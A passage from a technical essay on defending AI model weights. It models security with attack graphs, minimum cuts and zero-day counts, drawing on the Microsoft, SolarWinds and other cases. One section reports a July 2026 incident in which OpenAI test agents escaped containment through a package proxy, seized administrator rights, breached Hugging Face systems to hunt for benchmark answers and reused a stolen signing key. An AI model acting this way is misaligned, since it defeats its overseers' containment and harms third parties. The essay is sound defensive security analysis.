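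| A record of every token issued | The system accepted tokens it had never issued | Forces the attacker to tamper with the record as well |

The last measure turns f into a product, because the attacker needs both the key and a way to alter the record. Google adopted it for as much of its identity system as possible after attackers targeted the company in 2009. It doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins, because those services can't consult the record.

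Separate keys would protect model weights less than they would have protected Microsoft's customers, because a thief with the key to one inference server can copy the whole model, whereas a thief with one customer's key can read only that customer's e-mail. The important safeguard for weights is that a key for less sensitive systems must never work on sensitive ones, which is the separation that failed at Microsoft.

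### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, attackers used malicious code in Orion, a network management product from the American company SolarWinds, to get into the networks of its customers. According to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, the US government attributes the campaign to the Russian foreign intelligence service, the SVR. (CISA is the American agency for cybersecurity.)

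Many of these organisations ran their own identity systems, which issued signed statements of who each user was. Outside cloud services checked the signature to verify the user's identity. According to Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020), the attackers used administrator rights in the organisation's own network to obtain the certificate used to sign these statements. They could then impersonate any user in the cloud, including the most privileged ones, and they used this access to steal e-mails.

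The attackers also had an alternative. Instead of stealing the certificate, they could change the settings that determine whose signatures the cloud service accepts, as Microsoft (2020) noted in a later analysis. If $r$ is administrator rights over the identity system, $c$ is stealing the certificate and $m$ is changing the settings, then

$$f = r\,(c + m).$$

Locking the certificate in a tamper-proof device would have blocked $c$ but left $m$ open. In this small model, the strict choke point is $r$, the administrator rights, and the signing key is only a hub. There may be ways around even $r$. *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, mentions that attackers had forged logins through VMware identity products by using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor and the defender at the time of the attack. The advisory concludes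 that an attacker who compromises any component that authenticates users, assigns rights or signs tokens can abuse the trust in the whole system.

Before this campaign, a well-informed analyst could have drawn the certificate as a hub and the steps leading to it from administrator rights. Attackers had known and used the forgery technique since at least 2017, according to a fuller version of the advice that Schneier quotes in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. But few analysts would have drawn the first step, malicious code inside this particular supplier's product.

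That omission would have mattered less than the missing arrows in the Microsoft case. CISA had evidence that the attackers also got in by other means, and was investigating password guessing and badly protected administrator credentials. Whichever way they entered, they had to gain control over the identity system to forge logins. An organisation that protected this step well could have prevented the forgeries without suspecting Orion. At Microsoft, the missing arrows led directly into and out of the key, so there was no well-understood later step between the key and the mailboxes to protect instead.

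CISA also recommended looking for logins at the cloud service that have no matching event in the organisation's own identity system. This works like checking logins against the record of issued tokens, but more slowly. It can't stop a forged login, but it may reveal one before the attacker gets much further.

### Finding the cheapest permissions to remove

A large company has too many permissions for anyone to check by hand, so researchers have applied cut methods to identity systems. Dunagan and colleagues tested their program, Heat-ray, on records from one large organisation over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups of accounts. Its roughly 4.5 million arrows showed who had logged in where, who belonged to which group, and which accounts and groups had administrator rights on which machines.

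The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to. From 981 of them, an attacker could take over more than 1,000 others. Even if every ticket disappeared immediately after use and no login was repeated, an attacker starting from a typical machine could reach more than 700 others within a day.

Heat-ray does not look for a minimum cut, because it has no single goal to protect. Its designers considered the loss of thousands of ordinary computers unacceptable too. It looks for a sparsest cut, the set of arrows $F$ that separates the most pairs of machines for the lowest cost:

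$$\min_{F \subseteq E} \; \frac{\sum_{e \in F} c(e)}{\text{number of pairs } (u,v) \text{ that } F \text{ separates}}.$$

A pair $(u,v)$ is separated if an attacker on machine $u$ can no longer reach machine $v$. Suppose removing one permission would keep attackers on one lab computer from reaching 999 others, while removing ten permissions would keep attackers in one 500-machine department from reaching another of the same size. The first option separates 999 pairs per permission. The second separates 250,000 pairs, or 25,000 per permission, so it is the better choice.

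Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximates it. It takes a sample of machines, calculates the shortest attack paths from and to each one, and counts how many of these paths use each arrow. This is a version of the shared-path count, repeated after every round of changes. An administrator then accepts or rejects the proposed changes, and the program learns from these decisions how much trouble other changes would probably cause. If the administrator keeps a permission, Heat-ray assumes that the trouble of removing it outweighs the benefit.

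For the test, the researchers judged the proposals by fixed guidelines, such as removing administrator rights from groups with thousands of members and restricting the most powerful accounts to one secure machine each. Ten rounds took less than three hours, and they accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. They also tried simple rules that look only at a group's or account's immediate connections, much like MITRE's choke-point score. One rule ranked groups by the number of members times the number of machines they controlled. Another ranked accounts by the number of machines they logged in to times the number they controlled.

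| Changes made | Starting machines, out of 1,000, from which an attacker could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Simple rule for accounts | over 776 |
| Simple rule for groups | over 503 |
| Both simple rules | over 240 |
| Heat-ray, first round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The simple rule for groups found 167 groups whose rights the researchers could remove, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray found. Even combined with the rule for accounts, it left about six times as many dangerous starting machines as Heat-ray did. Ranking hubs by their direct connections helps, but it misses many permissions that matter because of what they lead to several steps later.

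All of these figures are calculations on the graph, which leaves out attacks that exploit software flaws. An attacker who lands on a random machine has about a 4% chance of hitting one of the 41 that remain dangerous, but an attacker who has studied the company can aim for the machines that its administrators use. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the number of dangerous machines could fall to zero, because administrators have to log in somewhere.

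### Hardening Active Directory

Most large companies manage accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory, and standard advice is to divide it into tiers. Tier 0 contains the most powerful accounts and the machines that control the identity system. Administrators may control things in their own tier or below, but nothing in a lower tier may give control of Tier 0. This is a cut, as in the ten-point example, because the company draws a line around Tier 0 and forbids every arrow that crosses it from below. A Tier 0 administrator who signs in to an ordinary office computer creates such an arrow, because an attacker on that computer can take over the login.

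Quang Huy Ngo's thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* studies how to restore the line when daily work has weakened it. Ngo argues that earlier models treat the graph as fixed although logins change all the time, consider only removing permissions, and often recommend removing permissions that the company needs.

Two of the thesis's four models place decoys, which are fake machines or accounts that reveal an attacker. One places them to minimize both the number of shortest paths to the top administrator accounts and the number of starting points from which an attacker can reach those accounts. The other allows for changing logins and places decoys to give defenders the most time to respond in the worst case. A decoy is more like an alarm than a block because it leaves every arrow in the graph, so a company can use one where it needs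 to keep the real permission.

In the other two models, the program chooses which permissions to ask an administrator about. If the administrator says a permission can go, it may become part of a cut set. If it has to stay, the program looks for another place to break the path. The questions end when the removable permissions form a complete cut set, or when the program finds an entire path of permissions that the company needs. In the second case, no cut set exists and the company has to change how it works. Ngo aims to reach one of these outcomes with as few questions as possible. In the last model, the program also applies an administrator's answers to other permissions with similar features.

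The thesis proves that all four problems are computationally intractable. The exact algorithm for choosing questions could handle only some of the test graphs, so Ngo relies on approximations, rules of thumb and reinforcement learning for the rest. Some of the experiments used artificial networks from two public generators. Real networks may have different weak points, and real administrators may give less consistent answers.

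### How concentrated are attack paths?

The case for starting with identity systems would be stronger if most attack paths in practice ran through a small share of systems. Many figures seem to support this, but they count different things and often come from companies that sell software for mapping attack paths. These companies' data cover only customers who chose to install the software, and only the kinds of path it can detect.

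Cyentia found that about 2% of exposures, meaning weaknesses an attacker could use, lie at choke points. That figure does not measure what share of attack paths use those exposures, or how many paths would stay open if a company fixed all of them. A 2025 survey by Atkinson, which Ngo cites, found that about 70% of users had at least one path to Tier 0. This is good evidence that the boundary around Tier 0 is often broken, but it does not show how many paths each user had, or whether the paths run through one shared system or hundreds.

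A share of paths is an unreliable answer to the question because near-duplicate machines inflate it, as the ten laptops did in the ten-point example. Real graphs contain far more near-duplicates, so a figure such as "95% of paths" may mostly reflect the number of similar laptops.

Dunagan and colleagues offer better evidence because they measured what was left after each set of changes. In the first round, they accepted only 78 changes, some of which affected thousands of accounts, and the number of dangerous starting machines fell from 981 to 453. Access in that organisation was clearly concentrated. But some dangerous machines remained after ten rounds and many more changes. The data also come from only one organisation, in 2007.

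A company that guards model weights can run the same test on its own graph by removing the permissions or systems that a vendor calls choke points and counting how many starting machines still lead to the weights. If none do, the vendor's choke points are a cut set for that graph.

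## Attack paths that the model leaves out

A set of controls can be a cut set for a graph and still fail to stop a thief, because the thief attacks the company's real systems. The case for buying the controls in a minimum cut rests on four premises:

1. The graph contains every route that an attacker could take.
2. Each control works as drawn, so a blocked step stays blocked.
3. The costs are right.
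4. The goal in the graph is what the attacker wants.

If all four premises are true, the company has found the cheapest way to stop the attacker. The third premise affects only whether the plan is the cheapest. With bad cost estimates, the company may choose a more expensive plan than necessary, as in the example where errors of 10% reversed the ranking, but that plan still closes every path. If any of the other three premises is false, the company may buy every control in the plan and still lose what it wanted to protect. The theft of Microsoft's signing key was partly a failure of the second premise, because a control that grants access gave it to the attacker. This section tests the first and fourth premises.

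No real company can meet the first premise, a complete attack graph, because no analyst knows every flaw in every program. A company that waited for a complete graph would never buy any protections. It can still rely on an incomplete graph if none of the missing routes bypass the cut, so it needs to know which kinds of omission would hide a bypass.

### What the 2002 proof covers

Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs include every attack possible in the model. This rules out mistakes by the program that draws the graph, but it does not guarantee the first premise, because the person who described the network may have left out something that makes a real attack possible.

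They also proved that the graphs are succinct, which means every state and step in them belongs to at least one successful attack. This keeps the graphs readable, but it removes information that an analyst needs when looking for omissions. Suppose the company in the ten-point example also has an internal server that supplies software packages to the build pipeline. An attacker in the pipeline could take over this server, but the analyst knows of no way to get from there to the weights. A succinct graph therefore leaves the server out. If the server has a forgotten connection to the outside, someone who studies only the graph will not see the server, where the missing arrow should start.

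An analyst looking for omissions should go back to the full description of the network, including machines that seem to lead nowhere and services that a firewall currently blocks.

### When a missing arrow defeats a cut

Suppose the company has blocked a cut set, and the real network contains one more arrow, from $u$ to $v$, that nobody drew. Let $X$ be the set of points that the attacker can still reach from $s$ after the blocks, and let $Y$ be the set of points from which the attacker could still get to $t$. No point belongs to both sets, because it would lie on an open path. The missing arrow defeats the cut exactly when

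$$u \in X \quad\text{and}\quad v \in Y.$$

One direction of the proof is easy. If $u$ is in $X$ and $v$ is in $Y$, the attacker can go from $s$ to $u$, take the missing arrow, and continue from $v$ to $t$.

For the other direction, suppose the missing arrow opens a path to the goal, and take such a path that visits no point twice. It must use the arrow from $u$ to $v$, since the blocks closed every path without it. The parts of the path before and after this arrow use only steps that were already open, so $u$ is in $X$ and $v$ is in $Y$.

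The condition also covers systems missing from the graph, because a hidden route through any number of them can be treated as a single arrow from the point where the route leaves the graph to the point where it returns.

Many omissions turn out to be harmless. The ten-point example has 13 arrows, and 90 would be possible, so 77 are missing. If the company blocks the two exits, G→t and M→t, the attacker can still reach the nine points other than $t$, but only $t$ itself is in $Y$. Nine arrows could lead from those points to $t$, and the company has blocked two of them. The other seven defeat the cut:

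- s→t, such as theft of a copy that the company gave to an outside partner
- L→t, A→t, B→t and I→t, which are ways out from the laptop, the administrator, the build pipeline and the identity system
- W→t, such as an automatic backup from the weight store to an outside cloud provider
- R→t, such as a maintenance link between the inference server and its manufacturer

A new path from the laptop to the build pipeline would not matter, because the attacker can already reach both and still has to get past the exits.

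Now suppose the company blocks L→I, A→I and B→R instead, for a cost of 10. The attacker can reach only s, L, A and B, but there are six points from which the goal is still within reach: I, W, R, G, M and t. That makes 24 possible arrows from one group to the other. Three are the blocked ones, and each of the other 21 would defeat the cut. The same calculation for all five cuts discussed earlier gives this table:

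| Where the defender draws the line | Cost | Points the attacker can still reach | Missing arrows that would defeat the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first entry | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| Before the identity system and the inference server | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Before the weights | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| Before the exits | 22 | 7 | 18 |
| At the exits | 7 | 9 | 7 |

In each of these cuts, every point belongs to $X$ or $Y$. The attacker has to cross from $X$ to $Y$ somewhere, so several missing arrows can defeat the cut together only if at least one of them would defeat it alone. But if the company blocks more than one complete cut, some points belong to neither set, and two missing arrows that are harmless separately can combine into a path.

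### Why the count is a poor guide

This count treats all missing arrows as equal, so it favors drawing the line at first entry, where only six would matter. Few security engineers would draw it there. One of the six, s→R, could be an unknown flaw in an inference server that accepts requests from the public and is probed every day. Another, s→M, would mean that an outsider obtains a portable drive containing the weights without first entering any of the company's systems.

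If each missing arrow $i$ exists with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them defeats the cut is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

If every arrow has a probability of 2%, the cut at the exits fails 13% of the time and the cut before the identity system and the inference server fails 35% of the time. If the company's engineers often set up backups without telling anyone, so that W→t has a probability of 40% instead, the cut at the exits fails 47% of the time. The other cut still fails 35% of the time, because it keeps the attacker away from the weight store, where the forgotten backup starts. This second cut is safer than the cut at the exits when the probability of W→t exceeds about 26%.

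The count also depends on how finely the analyst draws the graph, as the shared-path count did. If the graph shows ten laptops instead of one, the number of dangerous arrows rises from 7 to 16 for the cut at the exits and from 21 to 66 for the other cut. The extra laptops are near-copies of the first, so they probably share its unknown flaws, and treating those flaws as independent would exaggerate the risk.

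The count and the formula also don't account for an attacker who searches for a way out. If the cut is at the exits, the attacker can move through the rest of the network, including the weight store, and test possible ways out one after another. The attacker needs to find only one missing arrow and may have months to do so.

### What catalogues of past attacks omit

Records of past attacks could improve estimates of likelihood, but public reports omit many documented techniques. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources from 2022 and 2023 that reported which techniques attackers were using. In ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques that somebody has already documented, 36% of techniques and 85% of sub-techniques (more specific variants) appeared in none of these sources.

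An analyst who drew arrows only for techniques in these reports would leave out more than a third of the techniques on a public list. Some of the missing techniques may have been rare in those two years, but part of the gap reflects who was looking and how closely. Companies that manage security for clients or respond to break-ins reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated monitoring data or public information.

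The figure for sub-techniques is less alarming than it seems. An analyst can draw one general arrow for "steals a login" without knowing all the ways to steal one, and a control that makes every stolen login useless blocks them all. The missing detail matters more when a control stops only some of those ways, because a company that drew only the general arrow would wrongly mark the whole step as blocked.

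Such a comparison cannot find techniques that nobody has catalogued. RAND's inventories have the same limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against research know-how and say the list is not exhaustive, partly because attackers keep developing new techniques. Neither source gives a way to estimate how likely it is that an unknown arrow exists.

### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

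One response is to stop estimating likelihoods and count. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, assume that every service an attacker can connect to might contain a zero-day, or unknown flaw. They then ask how many different zero-days an attacker would need. For an asset $a$, such as administrator rights on a certain machine, the number is

$$k(a) = \min_{q \,\in\, \mathrm{seq}(a)} d(q),$$

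where $\mathrm{seq}(a)$ contains every sequence of steps that gives the attacker the asset, and $d(q)$ is the number of distinct zero-days that the sequence $q$ uses. (This $k$ is a number and has nothing to do with the signing key in the earlier formulas.) Steps that use known flaws add nothing to the count. If $k = 0$, the attacker can succeed with known methods alone. Ordinary hardening stops once $k$ is above zero, whereas Wang and colleagues want to push it higher.

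Nobody can describe a flaw that nobody has found, so analysts who include such flaws in a model use the same generic description for all of them. They assume that the attacker must already control a machine that can connect to the flawed one, and that the flaw must be in a service that accepts such connections. They also assume the worst case, in which exploiting the flaw may give the attacker any level of control over the flawed machine.

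Two rules prevent double counting. A flaw that an attacker uses on two machines counts once, because the attacker needs to discover it only once. Taking over a service and then its whole machine also counts as one flaw if nothing isolates the service from the rest of the machine.

The paper's main example is a network with two machines behind a firewall. Both run the same remote-login service, and machine 1 also runs a web server. The firewall lets outsiders connect only to machine 1, but the attacker wants control of machine 2. The administrator is choosing between an open policy, which accepts remote logins to machine 1 from anywhere, and a restricted policy, which accepts them only from approved addresses.

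| Attacker's route | Unknown flaws needed under the open policy | Unknown flaws needed under the restricted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on machine 1, then remote login on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remote login on machine 1, then remote login on machine 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then remote login on machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest number ($k$) | 1 | 2 |

The second route needs only one flaw under the open policy because both machines run the same remote-login service. Under the restricted policy, the attacker also needs a way around the list of approved addresses. None of the programs has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph would show no attack under either policy and would give the administrator no reason to accept the inconvenience of the restricted one.

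The method can also reveal that a sensible-looking change does harm. In another of their networks, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to control a server. The administrator adds a backup machine and opens a connection between the two. In one possible location, the attacker can use known flaws to get almost all the way to the backup, and then needs only one unknown flaw to control both machines. In a better location, the attacker needs three unknown flaws to control both. The better location helps against an attacker who wants to destroy every copy, but not against a thief, who needs only one copy and can still target the original. An extra copy of model weights can therefore lower $k$ or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

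Finding the exact $k$ is NP-hard, but a company can check fairly quickly whether $k$ exceeds a small number such as two. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the method assumes a complete attack graph. The analyst still has to know every machine, service and connection, though not every flaw. Those are easier to list than undiscovered flaws, but the backup that nobody reported would still be missing from the graph.

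The analyst must also decide how much to trust insiders. Wang and colleagues noted in the original 2010 version of the paper that an analyst who assumes a possible insider on every machine will conclude that no network is safe, whatever the company does. That is the most cautious assumption, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between controls.

### Are all unknown flaws equally hard to find?

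Wang and colleagues treat all zero-days as equally likely, a limitation they acknowledge. Suppose one design depends on a small, heavily tested gateway, and the attacker has a 0.5% chance of having a flaw in it. A second design depends on two ordinary programs, with an independent 20% chance of a flaw in each. The second design has the higher $k$, but the attacker has a 4% chance of having both flaws, eight times the chance of defeating the first design. A company that maximised $k$ would therefore choose the worse design. Wang and colleagues suggest giving different flaws different weights, but this requires the estimates of likelihood that the method was meant to avoid.

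How much protection a company gains by making attackers find one more flaw also depends on the attacker. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, independently, the chance of finding four is 1 in 10,000. At 80% each, it is 41%. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control systems, used four zero-days to spread. For a company that expects attackers that skilled, raising $k$ from one to two is a modest improvement.

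The same would be true if AI models made unknown flaws easy to find. In a 2026 incident, AI models found several such flaws in the service that was supposed to control their access to the outside.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and ran the tests without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

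The agents were looking for the answers to the test, which they thought Hugging Face might have, and were not trying to steal weights. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Almost all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents need to install software packages to do their work, and packages come from public sites on the internet. To avoid giving the agents direct access to those sites, OpenAI had them use an internal package proxy, a server that supplies packages on request. The design assumed that the proxy would reduce contact with the outside, but flaws that neither OpenAI nor the proxy's developer had known about made it what OpenAI calls the agents' "principal egress path".

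| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the proxy |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the proxy |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the proxy and closes the routes it has found |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents are back on the internet within about a day |
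| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and also obtain the key that signs the proxy's administrator tokens |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents with the break-in and begin to contain them |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. At OpenAI, agents in a later test found the stolen signing key among files earlier agents had left behind. They used it to make themselves administrators of the proxy again, and from there they gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's cloud machines. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

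The proxy fits the condition for a missing arrow. OpenAI had given every agent a login to it, and it could connect to the internet. An analyst who drew only the intended uses would have drawn an arrow for fetching packages and none for other traffic. An analyst who applied the assumptions of Wang and colleagues would have seen the danger without knowing about the flaws, because with those connections in place, one unknown flaw was enough for an agent to reach the internet ($k = 1$).

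OpenAI had found and closed real flaws, so after the rebuild on 5 and 6 July, a graph of known flaws would have shown the agents contained again when the tests resumed. But the agents could still reach the proxy, and they found another unknown flaw in it. Wang and colleagues assign one zero-day to each service, though they acknowledge that a real service may have more. Assuming one is enough to test whether an attacker can get through once, but it is little help in estimating how many repairs a service needs before it is safe.

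OpenAI concluded that denying a system direct internet access is not enough if the system can reach a shared service that has its own internet access. It also concluded that attackers can combine weaknesses into paths that are hard to see when engineers assess each weakness separately, which is also the original argument for attack graphs. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal and assumes that any one of them may fail. It warns that networks change quickly and that a few unrelated changes over some weeks can open a gap. A complete attack graph may therefore be missing arrows two months later.

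One incident can show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. A proxy that holds for years produces no incident reports. The incident also tested only one barrier, and a company that computed a minimum cut might have placed its barrier elsewhere.

It also does not show that the agents could have taken a frontier model. They sent out messages, requests and stolen login details, all of which are small. One of the larger files they moved through the proxy was 731 megabytes, and it was incoming. A 2-terabyte model is more than 2,700 times that size and would have had to go out, so a cap on outgoing data could have greatly hindered a theft of weights while hardly slowing what the agents actually did.

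The incident also bears on the fourth premise. An analyst at OpenAI who had marked the weights as the only goal on the graph would have had no reason to include another company's servers, where the agents expected to find what they were looking for.

### Rivals who don't need the weights

A thief who wants to run a particular model without its safeguards needs its weights. But a rival company that wants a competitive product has other options, none of which has to cross the cuts in the ten-point example.

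| What the rival obtains | What else the rival needs | What leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Computing power to run the model | Up to terabytes of data |
| Answers for distillation | A model to train, and the computing power to train it | Text sent to apparent customers |
| Research know-how | Computing power, training data and skilled engineers | A few pages, a conversation or a former employee |

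Distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, uses the same channel through which the stronger model's developer sells access. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation campaigns by Chinese firms, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly sent the requests through the developers' own services, cloud providers, and resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies say this greatly shortened the firms' development times and reduced their training costs.

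An egress limit sized for weights would barely slow this traffic. At about 17 bits per token, a billion tokens take up roughly 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of a 2-terabyte model. The cap of 1 megabyte per second in the earlier example would let that much through in about 35 minutes, and a cap tight enough to stop it would also stop paying customers.

The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. These measures depend on telling a distiller from an ordinary customer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, says detection is difficult because every method it describes for collecting a model's reasoning also has harmless uses.

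How much a rival gains from distillation is less certain than the volume of traffic. The agencies call distillation the core of the six firms' strategy, but that is one government's assessment of foreign competitors, and a token count doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from those tokens. The imitation may also lack abilities that the rival didn't think to ask about.

Research know-how can be worth more to a thief than stolen weights, which provide a single model that will become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of such techniques could match a result with roughly a third of the computing power, and could use the techniques again in its next model.

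A training recipe is of little use to a group that lacks the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, but the group could sell it to someone who has them. Anyone who can run the weights can use them immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so preventing theft of the weights also protects part of the know-how.

An egress limit does even less to protect know-how than to prevent distillation. The strictest cap in the earlier example, 4 kilobytes per second, would let a ten-page research plan out in less than eight seconds, and an employee could describe the plan over dinner without using the network. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources as the top threat. They thought even amateurs could exploit some of these sources, such as former employees and people who fall for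 a deception. An attack graph with know-how as its goal would need a point for almost every researcher, and its minimum cut could include the daily conversations that the research depends on.

These alternatives reduce the value of a cut around the weights by an amount that depends on the attacker. Suppose a rival would gain 100 from the weights and 60 from the best substitute, after paying for the extra work. If the company makes theft of the weights impossible, the rival switches to the substitute, so the cut removes only 40% of the gain. For a criminal group that can't train a model, the substitute might be worth 5, and the same cut removes 95%. A company mainly worried about a well-funded competitor may therefore do better to spend its next dollar on research secrecy or on detecting distillation, even if its graph still shows an open path to the weights.

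## Choosing controls when the graph is incomplete

A company has to buy controls to protect its weights before it knows which arrows are missing from its graph. It can put a second cut behind the first, spend everything on one very strong control, or rebuild its systems so that fewer routes can exist. It can also pay people to look for routes its analysts missed.

### Two cuts in sequence

In the ten-point example, blocking L→I, A→I and B→R costs 10, and blocking the two exits, G→t and M→t, costs 7. Either cut would be enough if the graph were complete. Buying both costs 17 and leaves the attacker able to reach only s, L, A and B, with no known arrow still open into t. A single arrow missing from the graph would then restore a path only if it were s→t, L→t, A→t or B→t.

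Another 13 pairs of missing arrows let an attacker bypass the two cuts only when both arrows are used together. In one such pair, a hidden route leads from the laptop into the weight store (L→W), and an unreported outside backup leads out of the store (W→t).

The table uses the same probabilities as before, 2% for each undrawn arrow and, in the last column, 40% for the forgotten backup. It assumes every blocked step stays blocked.

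| Plan | Cost | Single missing arrows that restore a path | Chance of failure | Chance of failure if a backup is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits only | 7 | 7 | 13% | 47% |
| Before the identity system and the inference server only | 10 | 21 | 35% | 35% |
| Both cuts | 17 | 4 | 8% | 12% |

If all omissions are equally unlikely, adding the second cut to the exits more than doubles the price and lowers the chance of failure by only five percentage points. The extra 10 is worth spending if losing the weights would cost the company more than about 200 in the same unit. If the forgotten backup is likely, that threshold falls to about 29. The second cut is useful mainly because the outcome no longer depends on a single guess about one arrow.

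The company could instead spend the whole 17 on a single control, such as a gateway of the highest quality. This is simpler because one team can understand, run and test it. But a better gateway does not stop an attacker who takes a route around it. RAND similarly says that more spending against one of its categories of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that a less secure extra copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system.

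A single strong control is easier to justify when the main worry is that controls break. Comparing the two policies then requires knowing how often two controls break together.

### Controls that fail together

If two controls each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time, but failures are often not independent. In the ten-point example, an attacker who takes over the identity system might log in as the person who manages the gateway and switch off its protections, so the failure of the first cut would cause the failure of the second.

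Suppose each control fails with probability $p$, and a share $\beta$ of its failures comes from a cause that defeats both controls at once. The chance that both fail is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

If each of two controls has a 10% chance of failing ($p = 10\%$) and a fifth of those failures come from a shared cause ($\beta = 20\%$), the shared cause contributes 2% to the chance that both fail. Two separate failures contribute another 0.64%, for a total of about 2.6%. That is more than two and a half times the 1% chance if all failures were independent.

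Extra layers don't help against the shared part. For the two, four and eight layers in RAND's benchmarks, if each layer fails 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is:

| Layers | All failures independent | A fifth of failures shared by every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 50 |

RAND tries to rule this out by definition. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if attackers had completely undermined the others. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This is sensible because a sound outer layer would otherwise hide a broken inner one. If two independent layers each fail one test in ten, a test of the whole system reveals a problem only once in a hundred tries.

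These figures allow a fairer comparison between the two policies. With the 2% arrows, if each of the two cuts as a whole fails 10% of the time and those failures are independent, an attacker gets through 12.0% of the time. A single cut at the exits that never fails still lets the attacker through 13.2% of the time because of the missing arrows. The two imperfect cuts are therefore slightly better, but if a fifth of their failures have a shared cause, the attacker's success rate against them rises to 12.9% and the advantage almost disappears.

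If the graph is complete, the ranking can reverse, because one control that fails 1% of the time is as good as the independent pair and better than the pair with shared causes. A company with a small, well-mapped network has a reasonable case for concentrating its money on one control, but a company whose engineers add connections every week does not.

### Buying from different suppliers

Two copies of the same product share their flaws, so an attacker who can break one can probably break the other. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues therefore require at least two encryptors from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between a company's protected facilities. An encryptor scrambles all traffic before it leaves a building. The second scrambles the output of the first, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. The requirement follows the NSA's "Rule of Two".

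Using two devices from different manufacturers protects against flaws in one company's hardware, built-in software or handling of keys. But the manufacturers may still use the same chip or free encryption library, and the draft's definition of "different suppliers" doesn't exclude this. One careless administrator can also misconfigure both devices.

The usual objection to using different suppliers is complexity. NIST, the American standards agency whose catalogue of controls the draft builds on, accepts that diversity reduces shared failures but warns that the added complexity and management work could lead to mistakes. The formula shows how many more failures those mistakes would have to cause to cancel the benefit. If using different suppliers reduces the shared part of failures from 20% to 5%, the mixed pair remains the better choice until each device's own failure rate rises from 10%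 to about 14.5%. A team that already struggles to configure one product could plausibly exceed that rate, but an experienced team probably would not.

Putting devices in series also makes outages more common. If two encryptors are each down 1% of the time, and each blocks all traffic when it is down, the link is down almost 2% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for this among their open questions. They are also unsure whether several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states.

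### Building a choke point

Each of the four arrows that defeat both cuts depends on a copy of the weights that the ten-point graph leaves out. The graph shows the weights in the weight store, on the inference server, and on their way out through the gateway or on a drive. An attacker who gets from s, L, A or B to the goal without touching any of these must have found another copy. This is a realistic concern because weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. If the company makes sure that no other copies exist, all four arrows disappear, and a thief needs at least two undrawn arrows to get past both cuts.

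A company can therefore create a choke point by redesigning its systems, even if its present network has none. RAND (2024) gives eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies, and three of them are redesigns of this kind:

- keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems
- reduce the number of people authorised to access them
- harden the interfaces, so that someone can work with the weights without being able to copy them

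RAND judged most of the eight feasible within about a year, and found that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented them.

For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. At most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of bribing or hacking any given person, independently. The chance of getting at least one of them in a year is 63% with 100 people and 18% with 20.

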